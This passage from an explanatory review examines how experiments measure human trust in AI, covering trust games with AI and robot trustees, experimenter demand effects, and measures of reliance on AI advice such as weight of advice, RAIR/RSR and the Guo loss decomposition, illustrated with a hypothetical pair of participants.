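Participants form their own beliefs about the machine's earnings when experimenters don't mention them, so leaving this information out may not avoid these effects. After the games, von Schenk and colleagues asked participants what they thought had happened to the money. In the group given no information, 41.9 percent thought nobody had received it, and only 3.8 percent thought the experimenter had kept it.

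The researchers then showed the same instructions to 150 other people, who didn't play. Only 18.2 percent of them thought that nobody would receive the money, and 21.4 percent thought that the experimenter would keep it. Players had a reason to prefer to believe that nobody would receive it, since it is easier to be selfish if nobody loses by it. The researchers conclude that people form self-serving beliefs about a machine's earnings.

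Players gave their answers after making their choices, so some may have chosen selfishly first and then found a belief to excuse it, in which case the belief didn't cause the choice. Either way, their answers aren't a neutral report of how they understood the instructions.

Telling participants that the machine keeps its earnings doesn't make it equivalent to a person either. von Schenk and colleagues cite a study in which 299 people rated, from 0 to 100, whether various parties need or want money. The average was 82.6 for humans and 25.8 for machines. The average was 64.6 when participants were asked whether people can program machines to behave as if they want money. People can therefore understand that a chatbot is programmed to win points without feeling that it deserves any.

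If the same is true of investors, comparisons between people and machines could be misleading. An investor might expect equal returns from a person and a chatbot but send the person $2 more as a gift. She would then appear to trust the chatbot less. This could be a problem for studies in which an AI plays for its own points, such as the one by Samson and Zaleskiewicz. It is less of a problem for the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, where ChatGPT made decisions for another participant, who kept the earnings.

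### Two robots and one average

If generosity makes up much of an investment, investors in Schniter and colleagues' experiment should have sent more money to the robot that played for another participant than to the one that played alone.

We can use Cox's published averages to estimate roughly how much more investors would send to a robot that plays for a person than to one that plays for nobody. Suppose trust accounts for $2.34 of the investment in either robot, and the $3.63 gift shrinks in proportion to the drop in generous choices that von Schenk and colleagues recorded. The gift would be about $2.95 when the robot plays for a person and $1.14 when it plays for nobody. Investors would then send $5.29 to the first robot and $3.48 to the second, a difference of about $1.80.

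In fact, they sent $6.18 and $6.11. Given how much investments varied, the true difference could plausibly be up to about $1, but $1.80 is unlikely. The $1.80 estimate is inexact because it combines different games and different groups of people. Still, generosity seems to have affected these investments much less than the dictator games suggest.

One possible reason is that participants in the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues never had to trust anyone. They were either dictators or second movers, so a generous choice only cost them money. An investor can hope to profit from what she sends, and this motive is the same for both robots. But it shouldn't completely hide generosity. The robots returned about a third of the tripled money, so an investor who guessed this could have made another participant considerably richer at little expected cost to herself.

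However, she might have been reluctant to fall behind. In the original trust game, an investor who sends $1 has $9 left while the trustee has $13. Participants in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment showed almost no generosity when they were behind. But that reluctance can't be the whole explanation, because people in Cox's second game gave $3.63 on average even though giving left them behind. Tripling the money may have made giving more attractive to them.

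Betrayal aversion could hide the effect of generosity when we compare a human trustee with the lone robot, because investors might send a person more out of generosity but less out of fear of betrayal. Neither robot could betray anyone, so comparing the two robots should show the effect of generosity more clearly. Investors sent them almost equal amounts.

Investors may also have been too busy working out what they would get back to think much about where the rest would go. A dictator has no return to calculate, so she is likely to think more about the other person's earnings. Investors who had sent less to the robot playing for a person did feel guiltier after the game, so they may have thought about the other participant only after deciding.

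The simplest explanation is that the amount people give in a dictator game is not a fixed part of what they invest. People who give $3.63 when giving is their only option may think quite differently when they can also earn money. This would also fit the 24 investors in Ashraf and colleagues' experiment who gave more than they invested. Samson and Zaleskiewicz's results suggest the same, since participants sent almost equal amounts to an AI and a human who supposedly wanted what was best for them, although only the human could have spent the money.

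Generosity may matter more in other versions of the game, for instance if the beneficiary is poor or the investor knows her. The direct test would be to run Cox's second game with each of Schniter's robots. If people gave much more to the robot playing for a person but still invested the same amount in both, researchers could no longer subtract gifts from investments as a separate sum.

### A bot that feels or plans

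Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of Experience Influences Altruism and Perception of Agency Influences Trust*, came close to such a test by using both a dictator game and a trust game with bots. They asked whether people's ideas about a machine's mind affect the two decisions differently. They drew on earlier research which found that people judge minds on two dimensions, experience (the capacity to feel) and agency (the capacity to plan and act).

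The 150 participants read two short statements about the bot, one on whether it could feel pain and the other on whether it could plan its actions and exercise self-control. In the dictator game, participants gave more to bots described as able to feel pain, regardless of what they had read about planning and self-control. In the trust game, they sent more to bots described as able to plan and control themselves, regardless of what they had read about pain.

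This supports the view that the investment is something other than generosity. If every investment included the gift a person would make in a dictator game, people should have sent more money in both games to a bot that felt pain. But in the text of their one-page summary, Oudah and colleagues give only the direction of these differences, not their size or precision. A study of this size could have missed a small effect of pain on investments. They also don't specify who received the bots' earnings, which von Schenk and colleagues found can greatly affect generosity.

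Participants sent more money to bots described as having agency, but the ability to plan and exercise self-control could also help a bot keep the money. Participants may have taken the description as a sign of general competence, like the skill ratings in Samson and Zaleskiewicz's experiment. The extra money may well reflect trust rather than generosity, but sending it would be appropriate only if bots with this description returned more.

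## Do participants invest because the experiment seems to expect it?

In a trust game, the experimenter gives the investor money and writes the instructions. The investor may send some of the money because she thinks the experimenter wants her to, which would be a demand effect. If demand effects are large, the amount people send to an AI partly measures how willing they are to please the experimenter.

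### Only one interesting thing to do

The investor can keep her money or send some to the trustee. If she keeps it all, the game ends before the trustee has a turn. Because the instructions explain how the money triples, she may think she is expected to send some. Sending nothing may also feel unfriendly. Someone who expects nothing back could therefore send a dollar or two just to take part.

Sapienza, Toldra-Simats and Zingales (2013), in *Understanding Trust*, found that small investments have less to do with trust than large ones. In their game with MBA students in Chicago, investors started with $50 and trustees with nothing. Investors' expectations were related to how much they sent only when they sent more than a quarter of their money. The researchers interpret smaller amounts as charity. Sending a quarter would leave both players with $37.50 even if the trustee returned nothing,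 so an investor might do it to share equally. She might also send a small amount to be polite to the experimenter, and we can't tell her motive from the amount alone.

When the instructions describe the trustee as an AI, participants can easily guess that the study is about trust in AI, but they will find it harder to guess what result the researchers want. Participants who think the researchers hope to find trust may send more, while those who think the researchers expect distrust may send less. Demand effects could therefore raise or lower the average investment, or cancel out.

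### Under the experimenter's eye

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, argue that laboratory participants know someone is recording their choices, and that this scrutiny makes them behave more generously than they would elsewhere. In their model, a person's utility from an action *a* is

*M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*),

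where *W* is the effect on her wealth and *M* is the moral benefit or cost. The stakes are *v*, *n* is the strength of the social norm against the action, and *s* is the amount of scrutiny. If the most profitable action seems wrong, more scrutiny moves her further away from it. Higher stakes usually bring her back towards it.

Some of Levitt and List's evidence comes from a dictator game with $10. Under ordinary conditions, 22 of 48 people gave at least $3. When the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what, only 12 of 77 did. Levitt and List acknowledge that two other studies cast doubt on this result. They also mention the economist George Loewenstein's objection that elaborate secrecy may itself suggest to participants that the experimenter expects them to behave badly.

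Other evidence comes from List's work with sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money. List then sent buyers to a card show, where the dealers didn't know they were in an experiment. Higher offers there brought little or no improvement in card quality when the dealers thought buyers couldn't check the cards or were unlikely to return.

The dealers were in the trustee's position, so their behavior is better evidence about trustworthiness than about trust. In the original trust game, which is more relevant to investors, Berg and colleagues hid choices even from the experimenter, and investors still sent about half their money. Being watched therefore can't be the main reason people invest, although anonymous investors can still guess what the experimenter wants and act on it.

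Scrutiny could still distort comparisons between people and machines. Investors who are being watched may feel mean keeping money from a person, but probably not from a program, since people feel little generosity towards machines. They might then send more to the person only because of the scrutiny, and we would conclude that they trusted the machine less.

### Telling participants what the researchers want

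Researchers can't easily observe what participants guess the experiment expects, but they can tell participants explicitly what they expect or want. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, did this in seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants and eleven common tasks. Some participants read a weak cue, which said that the researchers expected people who saw these instructions to do more, or less, than they normally would. Others read a strong cue, which said that they would "do us a favor" by doing more or less.

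The average choice people would make without any wish to please the experimenter should lie between the average choices under the two opposite cues. This requires that people on average move in the direction of the cue, and that the cue is stronger than any hint in the ordinary instructions.

In the trust game, each investor had $1 and could send any multiple of 20 cents to another person, the trustee. The experimenters doubled the amount sent instead of tripling it. The table shows the average amounts in cents. For trustees, it gives the average amount returned across all the amounts they might have received.

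| Choice and cue | Cue for less | Cue for more | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, weak cue | 43.0 | 45.5 | 0.08 |
| Investment, strong cue | 35.0 | 53.5 | 0.56 |
| Amount returned, weak cue | 34.8 | 39.8 | 0.29 |
| Amount returned, strong cue | 28.8 | 46.9 | 1.06 |

The weak cues changed investments by only 2.5 cents, which could be due to chance. With 352 investors, however, the true difference could plausibly be as large as 9 cents. Trustees responded more than investors did, but having a machine play the trustee removes that distortion. Across all eleven tasks, the difference averaged 0.13 standard deviations with weak cues and 0.6 with strong ones.

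Other results by de Quidt and colleagues support the method's assumptions. They had 999 people make a dictator or lottery choice without a cue and then again with a strong one. About 65 percent moved in the requested direction and only 5 percent moved the other way. No experiment can directly test whether a cue is stronger than the hints in ordinary instructions, but the effects of cues can be compared with those of other changes to an experiment. In the dictator game, people gave 17 percent less when weakly cued to give less than when weakly cued to give more. With strong cues, the difference was 42 percent. Earlier studies that made participants more anonymous, or varied whether a white foreigner was present, changed gifts by about 21 percent on average. So the weak cues may be slightly too weak to bound such influences, but the strong ones seem sufficient.

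Most participants will evidently change a small choice when a researcher asks them to, but they may not do so unasked, or every time they learn the hypothesis. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, told some of their 2,254 participants what the study was meant to show. This changed what people believed about the hypothesis but had no detectable effect on their behaviour, even in a dictator game, where de Quidt and colleagues had found one of their larger responses to weak cues.

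For most research, it matters more whether demand could reverse a conclusion than whether it changes an average. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested whether a dishonest researcher could produce a false result by giving strong, opposite cues to the two groups in a comparison. For example, people usually pay too much for a lottery with a small chance of winning and too little for one with a large chance. Laboratory participants whom the researchers asked to bid low on the first and high on the second still overpaid for the first by 74 cents and underpaid for the second by $2.89. Opposite cues did not eliminate any of the expected differences among students or online workers, but in the larger online samples they could create a false difference where none existed.

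In a recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that these effects are likely to be limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them. That seems right for trust between people, as long as nothing in the instructions resembles a request for a favor.

### What it costs to please

Trying to please the experimenter costs investors little money in the trust game, although economists often argue that real stakes discourage it by making it costly. In the experiment by de Quidt and colleagues, trustees under the weak cues returned about 31 percent of the doubled money, while investors needed 50 percent to break even. Investors therefore lost about 38 cents on average for each extra dollar they sent. An investor who sent 18.5 cents more, the whole difference in investment between the strong cues, gave up about 7 cents.

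In the usual game with tripled money, pleasing the experimenter can cost even less. Investors who sent money to Schniter and colleagues' lone robot lost between 3 and 4 cents per dollar. If the trustee returns a third of the tripled money on average, the investor breaks even, so sending more costs nothing on average, whether the investor starts with $10 or $1,000. Higher stakes would make the investment riskier without lowering its average rate of return. The economists' reply is stronger when the trustee returns much less than a third, because an investor who knows this gives up real money to please the experimenter.

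The stakes are also often tiny. In Samson and Zaleskiewicz's experiment, an investor who sent everything to an AI risked ten pence. Sapienza and colleagues offered $50, but they paid students for only one of seven games and lotteries, and if that was the trust game, only one of its three decisions counted. If every game and decision was equally likely to count, the $50 was worth about $2.40 on average when the investor decided how much to send.

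Direct evidence is mixed on whether payment changes how much cues about the experimenter's expectations influence participants. In dictator and lottery tasks, de Quidt and colleagues found that cues influenced paid and unpaid participants about equally. But in a key-pressing task, strong cues had about 3.5 times as much effect on participants who earned nothing for their effort as on those who earned a cent per 100 points. De Quidt and colleagues didn't compare paid and unpaid versions of the trust game. A few extra dollars also don't necessarily change generosity. Levitt and List cite one study in which the typical dictator gave 40 percent of $10 but 20 percent of $100, and another that found no noticeable difference between $10 and $40.

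### People who treat a computer like a person

An investor may send money because she is confused about the game and acts as if its rules were different, rather than out of trust or a wish to please anyone. Experimenter demand, by contrast, can influence someone who understands the rules perfectly.

Nielsen, Thielmann and colleagues (2022) studied this in three experiments in *Sharing Money With Humans Versus Computers*. One used a dictator game and two used a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common fund. Participants gave money to a computer as well as to people, and those who gave more to the computer tended to give more to people too. Those who gave to the computer reported acting as if they were playing with humans. The researchers conclude that giving reflects both confusion and real concern for others.

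"Confusion" may not be the right word for all of this. An earlier conference abstract, *Kindly Confused?* (Nielsen, Thielmann and colleagues, 2021), reported that "social" variables predicted cooperation with computers, and argued that this blurs the distinction between kindness and confusion. A kind person may know that a computer has no use for money and still share with it out of habit. Levitt and List describe a similar habit in games played only once. In everyday life, people usually meet each other again, so they may protect their reputation even when the experimenter has told them there will be no second round.

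Nielsen and colleagues didn't use a trust game, but the same habit would be a serious problem in one. If investors act as if an AI were a person, their investments measure their trust in people. They would also send similar amounts to AIs and people, which researchers could mistake for evidence that people trust machines as much as humans. Schniter and colleagues found equal investments in robots and humans. Their quiz should have caught investors who misunderstood the rules, but it wouldn't have caught this habit. However, investors had weaker feelings towards the robot than towards humans, which suggests that they hadn't entirely forgotten what it was.

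### All or nothing

The options people are given also affect how much they send. In *Investment Choice Architecture in Trust Games*, Gómez-Miñambres, Schniter and Shields (2019) gave investors $10 and let some send any amount, while others had to send everything or nothing. Investors who could send any amount sent $5.60 on average. Those with only two options averaged $7.71, which means more than three quarters of them sent everything.

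These investors probably didn't consider their trustees more trustworthy. Someone who would have sent $6 but must choose between $0 and $10 may send $10 because it is closer to what she wants or because sending nothing feels rude. The trustees seem to have recognized this. When they received $30, they returned $13.00 to investors who could have sent a smaller amount, but only $10.03 to those whose only other option was $0. Sending $10 therefore earned investors $3 in the first version and 3 cents in the second. A different group of participants also judged investors who sent everything to be less trusting when they had only two options.

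Researchers therefore can't compare percentages between games with different options. Schniter and colleagues' investors were free to choose the amount they sent, and on average they sent 61 percent of their money to the lone robot. Dvorak and colleagues' investors could send only 2 units or nothing, and 62 percent of them sent the 2 units to ChatGPT.

### The same investor fifteen minutes later

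If the investment measures a stable level of trust, a person should send about the same amount when she plays again soon afterwards. Cloléry, Hollard and colleagues (2022), in *Should we trust measures of trust?*, had 155 students, most or all of them from top engineering schools, repeat the game after about 15 minutes. In between, they counted digits and solved puzzles while remembering a seven-digit number, which made the repetition less obvious. The students also twice answered a survey question about trusting others.

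The researchers treat each answer as the sum of a true value and a random error, so the share of variation due to error is one minus the correlation between the two answers. This share was 14.9 percent for investments, 8.2 percent for the fraction returned and 4.9 percent for the survey question, compared with 45 percent for the usual lottery test of risk aversion.

Cloléry and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, because the delay was short and the students were unusually able. In the noisiest subgroup, the share reached 37 percent. However, people can easily remember a number they chose 15 minutes earlier, which may make the survey question look more reliable than it is.

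Measurement noise doesn't explain why surveys and games often disagree. The study of *homo economicus* found a correlation of 0.39 between survey and game scores. If its measures were as noisy as those of Cloléry and colleagues, removing the noise would raise the correlation only to about 0.43.

A measure can give consistent results and still be wrong. An investor who sends $5 to be polite will probably send $5 again fifteen minutes later. Repeating the game can reveal carelessness and indecision, but it can't distinguish trust from a steady wish to please the experimenter.

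### Demand effects in studies of AI

None of the experiments with AI trustees discussed so far measured demand effects. De Quidt and colleagues did, but their investors played with people, so their bounds give only a rough idea of which results demand effects could have distorted. Suppose two trustees would attract equal investments if participants didn't care what the experimenter wanted. By those bounds, demand effects could create a false difference of up to 2.5 percent of the investor's money if the experiment's hints were comparable to the weak cues, and up to 18.5 percent if they were comparable to the strong ones.

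In Samson and Zaleskiewicz's experiment, investments in the well-meaning and selfish versions of the AI differed by 28.5 percent of the tokens. Experimenter demand alone probably didn't produce so large a gap. The difference between the human and the AI was only about 7 percent of the tokens, so cues stronger than the weak ones could have produced it.

The design of a study affects how easily participants can guess what it compares. Dvorak and colleagues' investors made decisions about both a human and ChatGPT, so they could see that the study compared the two. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' participants each met only one chatbot and had no obvious way of knowing that others had met a more or less humanlike version. Demand effects are therefore unlikely to explain the equal investments in that study. They would also have had to cancel out a real difference almost exactly.

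Studies of decision aids have the same weakness. A participant answers a question, sees the AI's recommendation and can then change her answer. She can reasonably guess that the researchers are testing whether the advice influences her, and she may change her answer to be helpful. If the AI is wrong, this looks like over-reliance. In a study that warns her about AI errors, she may instead reject good advice to show that she was paying attention. If she is paid for correct answers, both responses lower her expected earnings whenever she has some idea of who is right.

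Experimenter demand would probably affect how often a participant follows the AI more than how well she chooses when to follow it. She can follow more advice just by deciding to, but wanting to please the researchers won't help her recognize a wrong answer.

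## How do studies of decision aids measure reliance?

Researchers who study decision aids usually know the right answer to every question they ask, so they can check whether a participant was right to follow the AI. In many trust games with AI, researchers can't check this because nobody has set or measured how much the machine returns. Researchers who study decision aids still have to choose how to score participants, and the same person can score well on one common measure and poorly on another.

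### Answer, advice, answer

The standard procedure comes from psychology, where researchers used it to study how people take advice from each other. A participant answers a question, sees an advisor's answer and then gives a final answer, which may be the same as before. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, with the participant as the judge. Studies of decision aids put an AI in the advisor's place.

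Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used the procedure with hotel reviews, some genuine and some faked by crowd workers. Each of the 199 participants judged whether 16 reviews were genuine or fake. After judging each one, they saw the AI's answer and could change their own. They earned a base payment of 5.83 euros plus 12 cents for every correct decision, so the task was incentivized, as a trust game is. The researchers gave no feedback on these 16 reviews, so participants couldn't learn from results how often the AI was right.

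A participant's first answer shows what she would have done without the AI. If she thinks a review is fake, and the AI then agrees with her, she may have ignored its advice even though her final answer matches it. Some studies show the question and the advice together and collect only one answer, so researchers can't tell whether the participant followed the advice or would have given the same answer without it. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found that 20 collected a first answer.

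### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's, including those the person would have given anyway. Suppose a person and an AI are each right on 80 percent of yes-or-no questions and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 68 percent even if the person never looks at the advice.

The switching rate is the share of answers that a person changes after seeing the AI's answer. It excludes cases where the person had already reached the same answer as the AI, but a doctor who drops a correct diagnosis for a wrong one raises the rate as much as a doctor who corrects a mistake.

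When the answer is a number, people can also move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then use the weight of advice,

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of cancer at 10 percent, a program puts it at 20 percent, and the doctor settles on 15 percent. The weight of advice is 0.5, whether or not the advice made her estimate more accurate. If the true risk is 20 percent, she has halved her error, but if it is 12 percent, her error has grown from two percentage points to three.

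*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, cites an experiment in which general practitioners gave a program's cancer risk estimates an average weight of about 0.54. It interprets this as a moderate anchoring effect, meaning that the program's estimates pulled the doctors' own estimates towards them. But it also cites the view that a weight of 0.5 is generally rational when advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. By that standard, the doctors on average relied on the program about as much as they should have.

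Whether they were depends on how accurate the program was. If two estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the weight on the advice that gives the smallest average squared error is

*v*ₚ / (*v*ₚ + *v*ₐ),

where *v*ₚ is the variance of the person's errors and *v*ₐ the variance of the adviser's. Equally accurate estimates deserve equal weight. If the program's typical error is half the size of the doctor's, its variance is a quarter of hers, and she should give its estimate a weight of 0.8. A weight of 0.54 would then be under-reliance. If the doctor and the program work from the same patient records, their errors probably aren't independent and the calculation changes again. According to the research on human advisers that *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) summarizes, people tend to stick too closely to their own first estimates.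 The evidence it cites on whether they follow algorithms more or less readily than they follow people is mixed.

The weight of advice also has no defined value when the advice equals the first answer, and it can be very large when the two are close. A person who starts at 50, hears 51 and settles on 54 has a weight of 4. In a supplementary analysis, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) drops every round in which the advice and the first answer differ by less than five units, then sets any remaining weight below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. This makes the average more stable but hides people who move away from the advice or overshoot it. The paper's main estimate instead pools the rounds and gives more influence to rounds with large differences.

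### Two people with the same score

In a hypothetical example, Ana and Ben each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions with help from the same AI. Before seeing its advice, each answers 60 correctly. The AI is right on 80. When the AI agrees with them, they keep their answer. The table shows how often each person follows the AI when it disagrees.

| First answer and advice | Questions | Ana follows the AI | Ben follows the AI |
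|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | No disagreement | No disagreement |
| Both wrong | 10 | No disagreement | No disagreement |
| Only the AI right | 30 | 24 | 18 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 8 | 2 |

Ana finishes with 50 + 24 + 2 = 76 right answers, and Ben with 50 + 18 + 8 = 76. A researcher who recorded only accuracy would find no difference between them.

Yet Ana and Ben use the AI differently. Ana follows it in 80 percent of disagreements, whether it is right or wrong. Ben follows it in 60 percent of disagreements when it is right and 20 percent when it is wrong, so he can tell good advice from bad to some extent.

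Agreement and switching rates don't show whether people rely on the AI appropriately. Ana agrees with the AI on 92 questions and switches on 32, while Ben agrees on 80 and switches on 20. Ben rejects 12 of the AI's correct answers and ends up with 12 of its wrong ones, but he may look perfectly calibrated because his agreement rate happens to equal the AI's accuracy.

### Two ratios

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios that separate these cases. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the questions on which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right:

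RAIR = questions on which the person switches to the right answer / questions on which only the AI was right.

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the questions on which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong:

RSR = questions on which the person keeps the right answer / questions on which only the person was right.

Ana's RAIR is 24/30, or 80 percent, and her RSR is 2/10, or 20 percent. Ben's RAIR is 60 percent and his RSR is 80 percent. Under-reliance is how far RAIR falls below 100 percent, and over-reliance is how far RSR falls below 100 percent. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) uses the same two ratios for another task with genuine and deceptive reviews.

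Both ratios exclude questions on which the AI's advice matches the person's first answer. Schemmer and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in those cases whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. They also see an ethical difference between advice that leads someone to abandon a correct answer and advice that matches a mistake she had already made.

A researcher needs both ratios, because a person can raise RAIR just by following the AI more often and RSR just by following it less often. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations with examples had an RAIR estimated to be 0.3 to 32.9 percent higher than those whose explanations only highlighted features of the case. But their RSR was 1.0 to 24.6 percent lower than that of participants who saw no explanation. Reporting only RAIR would have made the examples look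 like an improvement.

We can measure discrimination as the difference between how often a person follows right advice and how often she follows wrong advice, which equals the sum of the two ratios minus 1. It is 0 for Ana and 0.4 for Ben.

Some participants in the hotel review experiment saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw which words had influenced it. Those who saw only the verdict had a RAIR of 29.6 percent and an RSR of 71.9 percent, which means they followed right advice 29.6 percent of the time and wrong advice 28.1 percent of the time. They were reluctant to change their minds, and there is little evidence that they could tell when they should. Schemmer and colleagues, however, take the high RSR as a sign that participants could recognize wrong advice.

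With explanations, RAIR rose to 38.9 percent, while RSR hardly changed, at 69.4 percent. The gap between how often participants followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice therefore grew from about 1.5 percentage points to about 8, which suggests the explanations helped them a little to tell right advice from wrong. But each ratio has a standard error of about three points, so the improvement is uncertain.

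Participants also rated their trust in the AI. Those who reported more trust had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, so they followed more of its good advice and more of its bad advice. These relationships were weak, but they suggest that even a perfect measure of trust might predict how often people follow an AI without predicting whether their reliance is appropriate.

Studies sometimes report a single percentage for how often people either follow right advice or reject wrong advice. If the AI is usually right, this percentage can rise merely because people follow its advice more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations increased the percentage by 2.1 points with one kind of advice and 3.8 points with another. But their effect on how often participants followed advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations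 helped people tell the two apart.

Schemmer and colleagues don't treat any particular RAIR or RSR as appropriate. By their definition, a person relies appropriately on an AI if the two together do better than either would alone. Ana and Ben both fail this test, because the AI alone would get 80 right. When people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with them, they beat the AI only if the errors they catch outnumber the correct answers they reject:

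RSR × (questions only the person had right) > (1 − RAIR) × (questions only the AI had right).

Ben catches eight of the AI's errors but rejects 12 of its correct answers, so he fails the test. To pass while catching the same eight errors, he would have to follow the AI on at least 23 of the 30 questions where only it was right. The participants in the hotel review experiment also failed, since advice didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

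### Too much reliance or the wrong cases

Ana and Ben each give four fewer correct answers than the AI, but for different reasons. The framework of Guo and colleagues separates the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

It starts with two reference scores. The baseline is the score from always following the AI or from never following it, whichever is higher. Here it is 80. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the person's answer and the AI's on every question. If the decision-maker can always tell which answer is right, she scores 90, because both answers are wrong on the other ten questions. She follows the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 75 percent.

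An ideal decision-maker who followed the AI as often as Ana does, in 32 disagreements, would follow it in all 30 where it is right and in two where it is wrong, and would get 88 answers right. Ana therefore loses two correct answers by relying on the AI slightly too often and another 12 by relying on it in the wrong cases. An ideal decision-maker who followed the AI only 20 times, as Ben does, would get 80 right. Ben therefore loses ten correct answers by relying on the AI too rarely and four by relying on it in the wrong cases.

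| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level (appropriate level: 75 percent) | 80 percent | 50 percent |
| Best possible score at that level | 88 | 80 |
| Actual score | 76 | 76 |
| Answers lost by relying too much or too little | 2 | 10 |
| Answers lost through poor discrimination | 12 | 4 |

Guo and colleagues divide these losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is ten answers here. Ana's losses become 0.2 and 1.2, and Ben's become 1.0 and 0.4. Each person's total is 1.4. A total above 1 means the person would have done better by following the simpler baseline policy.

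Ben would benefit from learning how accurate the AI is, which would give him a reason to follow it more, whereas Ana needs to know when the AI is likely to fail. Guo and colleagues admit that the two losses are harder to treat separately in practice, because a change that reduces one will probably affect the other.

Ana's case also shows a contradiction that motivated the framework. She does worse than the AI alone, which suggests that she should rely on it more. But when she and the AI disagreed, she made eight mistakes by accepting wrong advice and only six by rejecting right advice, which suggests that she should rely on it less. In the framework, her reliance level is a little too high, but this hurts her performance very little.

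That conclusion depends on what Ana could have known. If nothing about the questions hinted at when the AI was wrong, the best policy would be to follow it every time and get 80. Ana follows it in 80 percent of disagreements, so the same answers would then count as under-reliance instead of over-reliance, and this would explain her whole loss. In our example, however, the questions must contain some clue to the AI's errors, because Ben follows the AI in half of the disagreements and gets 76. Someone who did that without any hints would get 70 on average.

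Guo and colleagues' cautious version of the benchmark groups similar cases and lets the ideal decision-maker learn only which answer does better in each group. They choose the number of groups by checking the estimates against data they had set aside, so that the decision-maker doesn't benefit from chance patterns.

They also applied the framework to an earlier hotel review experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, which measured trust by how often people accepted the AI's advice. The AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained very little from their answers, and always following the AI would have outperformed the participants in every condition. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to finding teams that outperform the AI. When the AI is this much better, accepting its advice more often improves performance, but people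 can do that without learning anything about individual reviews.

### Three views in 22 studies

Raees and Papangelis found that researchers disagree on what should count as appropriate reliance. From 729 search results, they selected 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, and excluded those that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Even these 22 experiments fall into three groups.

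Ten take what the review calls the traditional view, which is based only on the AI's advice and the final answer. Ten take the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two take the dominance view, developed by Federico Cabitza and colleagues, which concerns whether the technology's influence on a decision was beneficial or harmful. The table applies the review's labels to Ana's and Ben's answers. It omits the two outcomes in which a person abandons an answer that the AI has confirmed, because neither occurs here.

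| First answer, advice, final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 24 | 18 |
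| Wrong, right, wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 6 | 12 |
| Right, wrong, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 2 | 8 |
| Right, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 8 | 2 |

On the traditional view, Ben over-relies on 12 of the 20 questions that the AI gets wrong, or 60 percent. The appropriateness view excludes the ten mistakes he shares with the AI, so he over-relies on two of the remaining ten questions, or 20 percent. On the dominance view, some good decisions also count as "over-reliance", such as switching from a wrong answer to a right one. Readers therefore can't compare over-reliance rates from different studies without checking which definition each study uses.

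*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) offers another standard, for studies that collect only one answer. It compares the share of the AI's answers that a person accepts with the AI's accuracy. A higher share counts as over-reliance and a lower share as under-reliance. Ben accepts 80 percent of the answers from an AI that is 80 percent accurate, so by this standard he relies on it the right amount, although in Guo and colleagues' framework he relies on it far too little.

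The disagreement comes from the ten questions on which Ben and the AI make the same mistake. Schoeffer and colleagues' ideal person would reject the AI's answer on those questions too and get all 100 right, whereas Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker can only choose between two wrong answers.

Like Guo and colleagues, Schoeffer and colleagues distinguish how much a person relies on an AI from how well she relies on it. In their example, someone accepts seven of ten answers from an AI that is right seven times. Depending on which seven she accepts, she can make ten, eight, six or four correct decisions. They score the quality of reliance from 0, for the worst accuracy possible at a given acceptance rate, to 1, for the best. Ana scores 0.25, because she could have got from 72 to 88 right at her acceptance rate, while Ben scores 0.40 on a possible range of 60 to 100. So even without their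 first answers, a researcher could tell that Ben is better than Ana at choosing which of the AI's answers to accept.

The 22 studies also differ in which measures they report. Thirteen report over-reliance and eight report under-reliance. Ten report RAIR and nine report RSR, so at least one study reports RAIR without RSR.

A more serious limitation is that 20 of the 22 studies used novices. In about 45 percent of the studies, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven studies used a simulated AI. People need some knowledge of a subject to notice that advice about it is wrong. The participants in the hotel review experiment were right only about 55 percent of the time on their own, when guessing would have given 50 percent, so they had little knowledge to check the AI's verdicts against. Their poor ability to tell its correct verdicts from its wrong ones doesn't show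 how well a radiologist would spot a program's mistakes on an X-ray.

### How the first answer affects the final one

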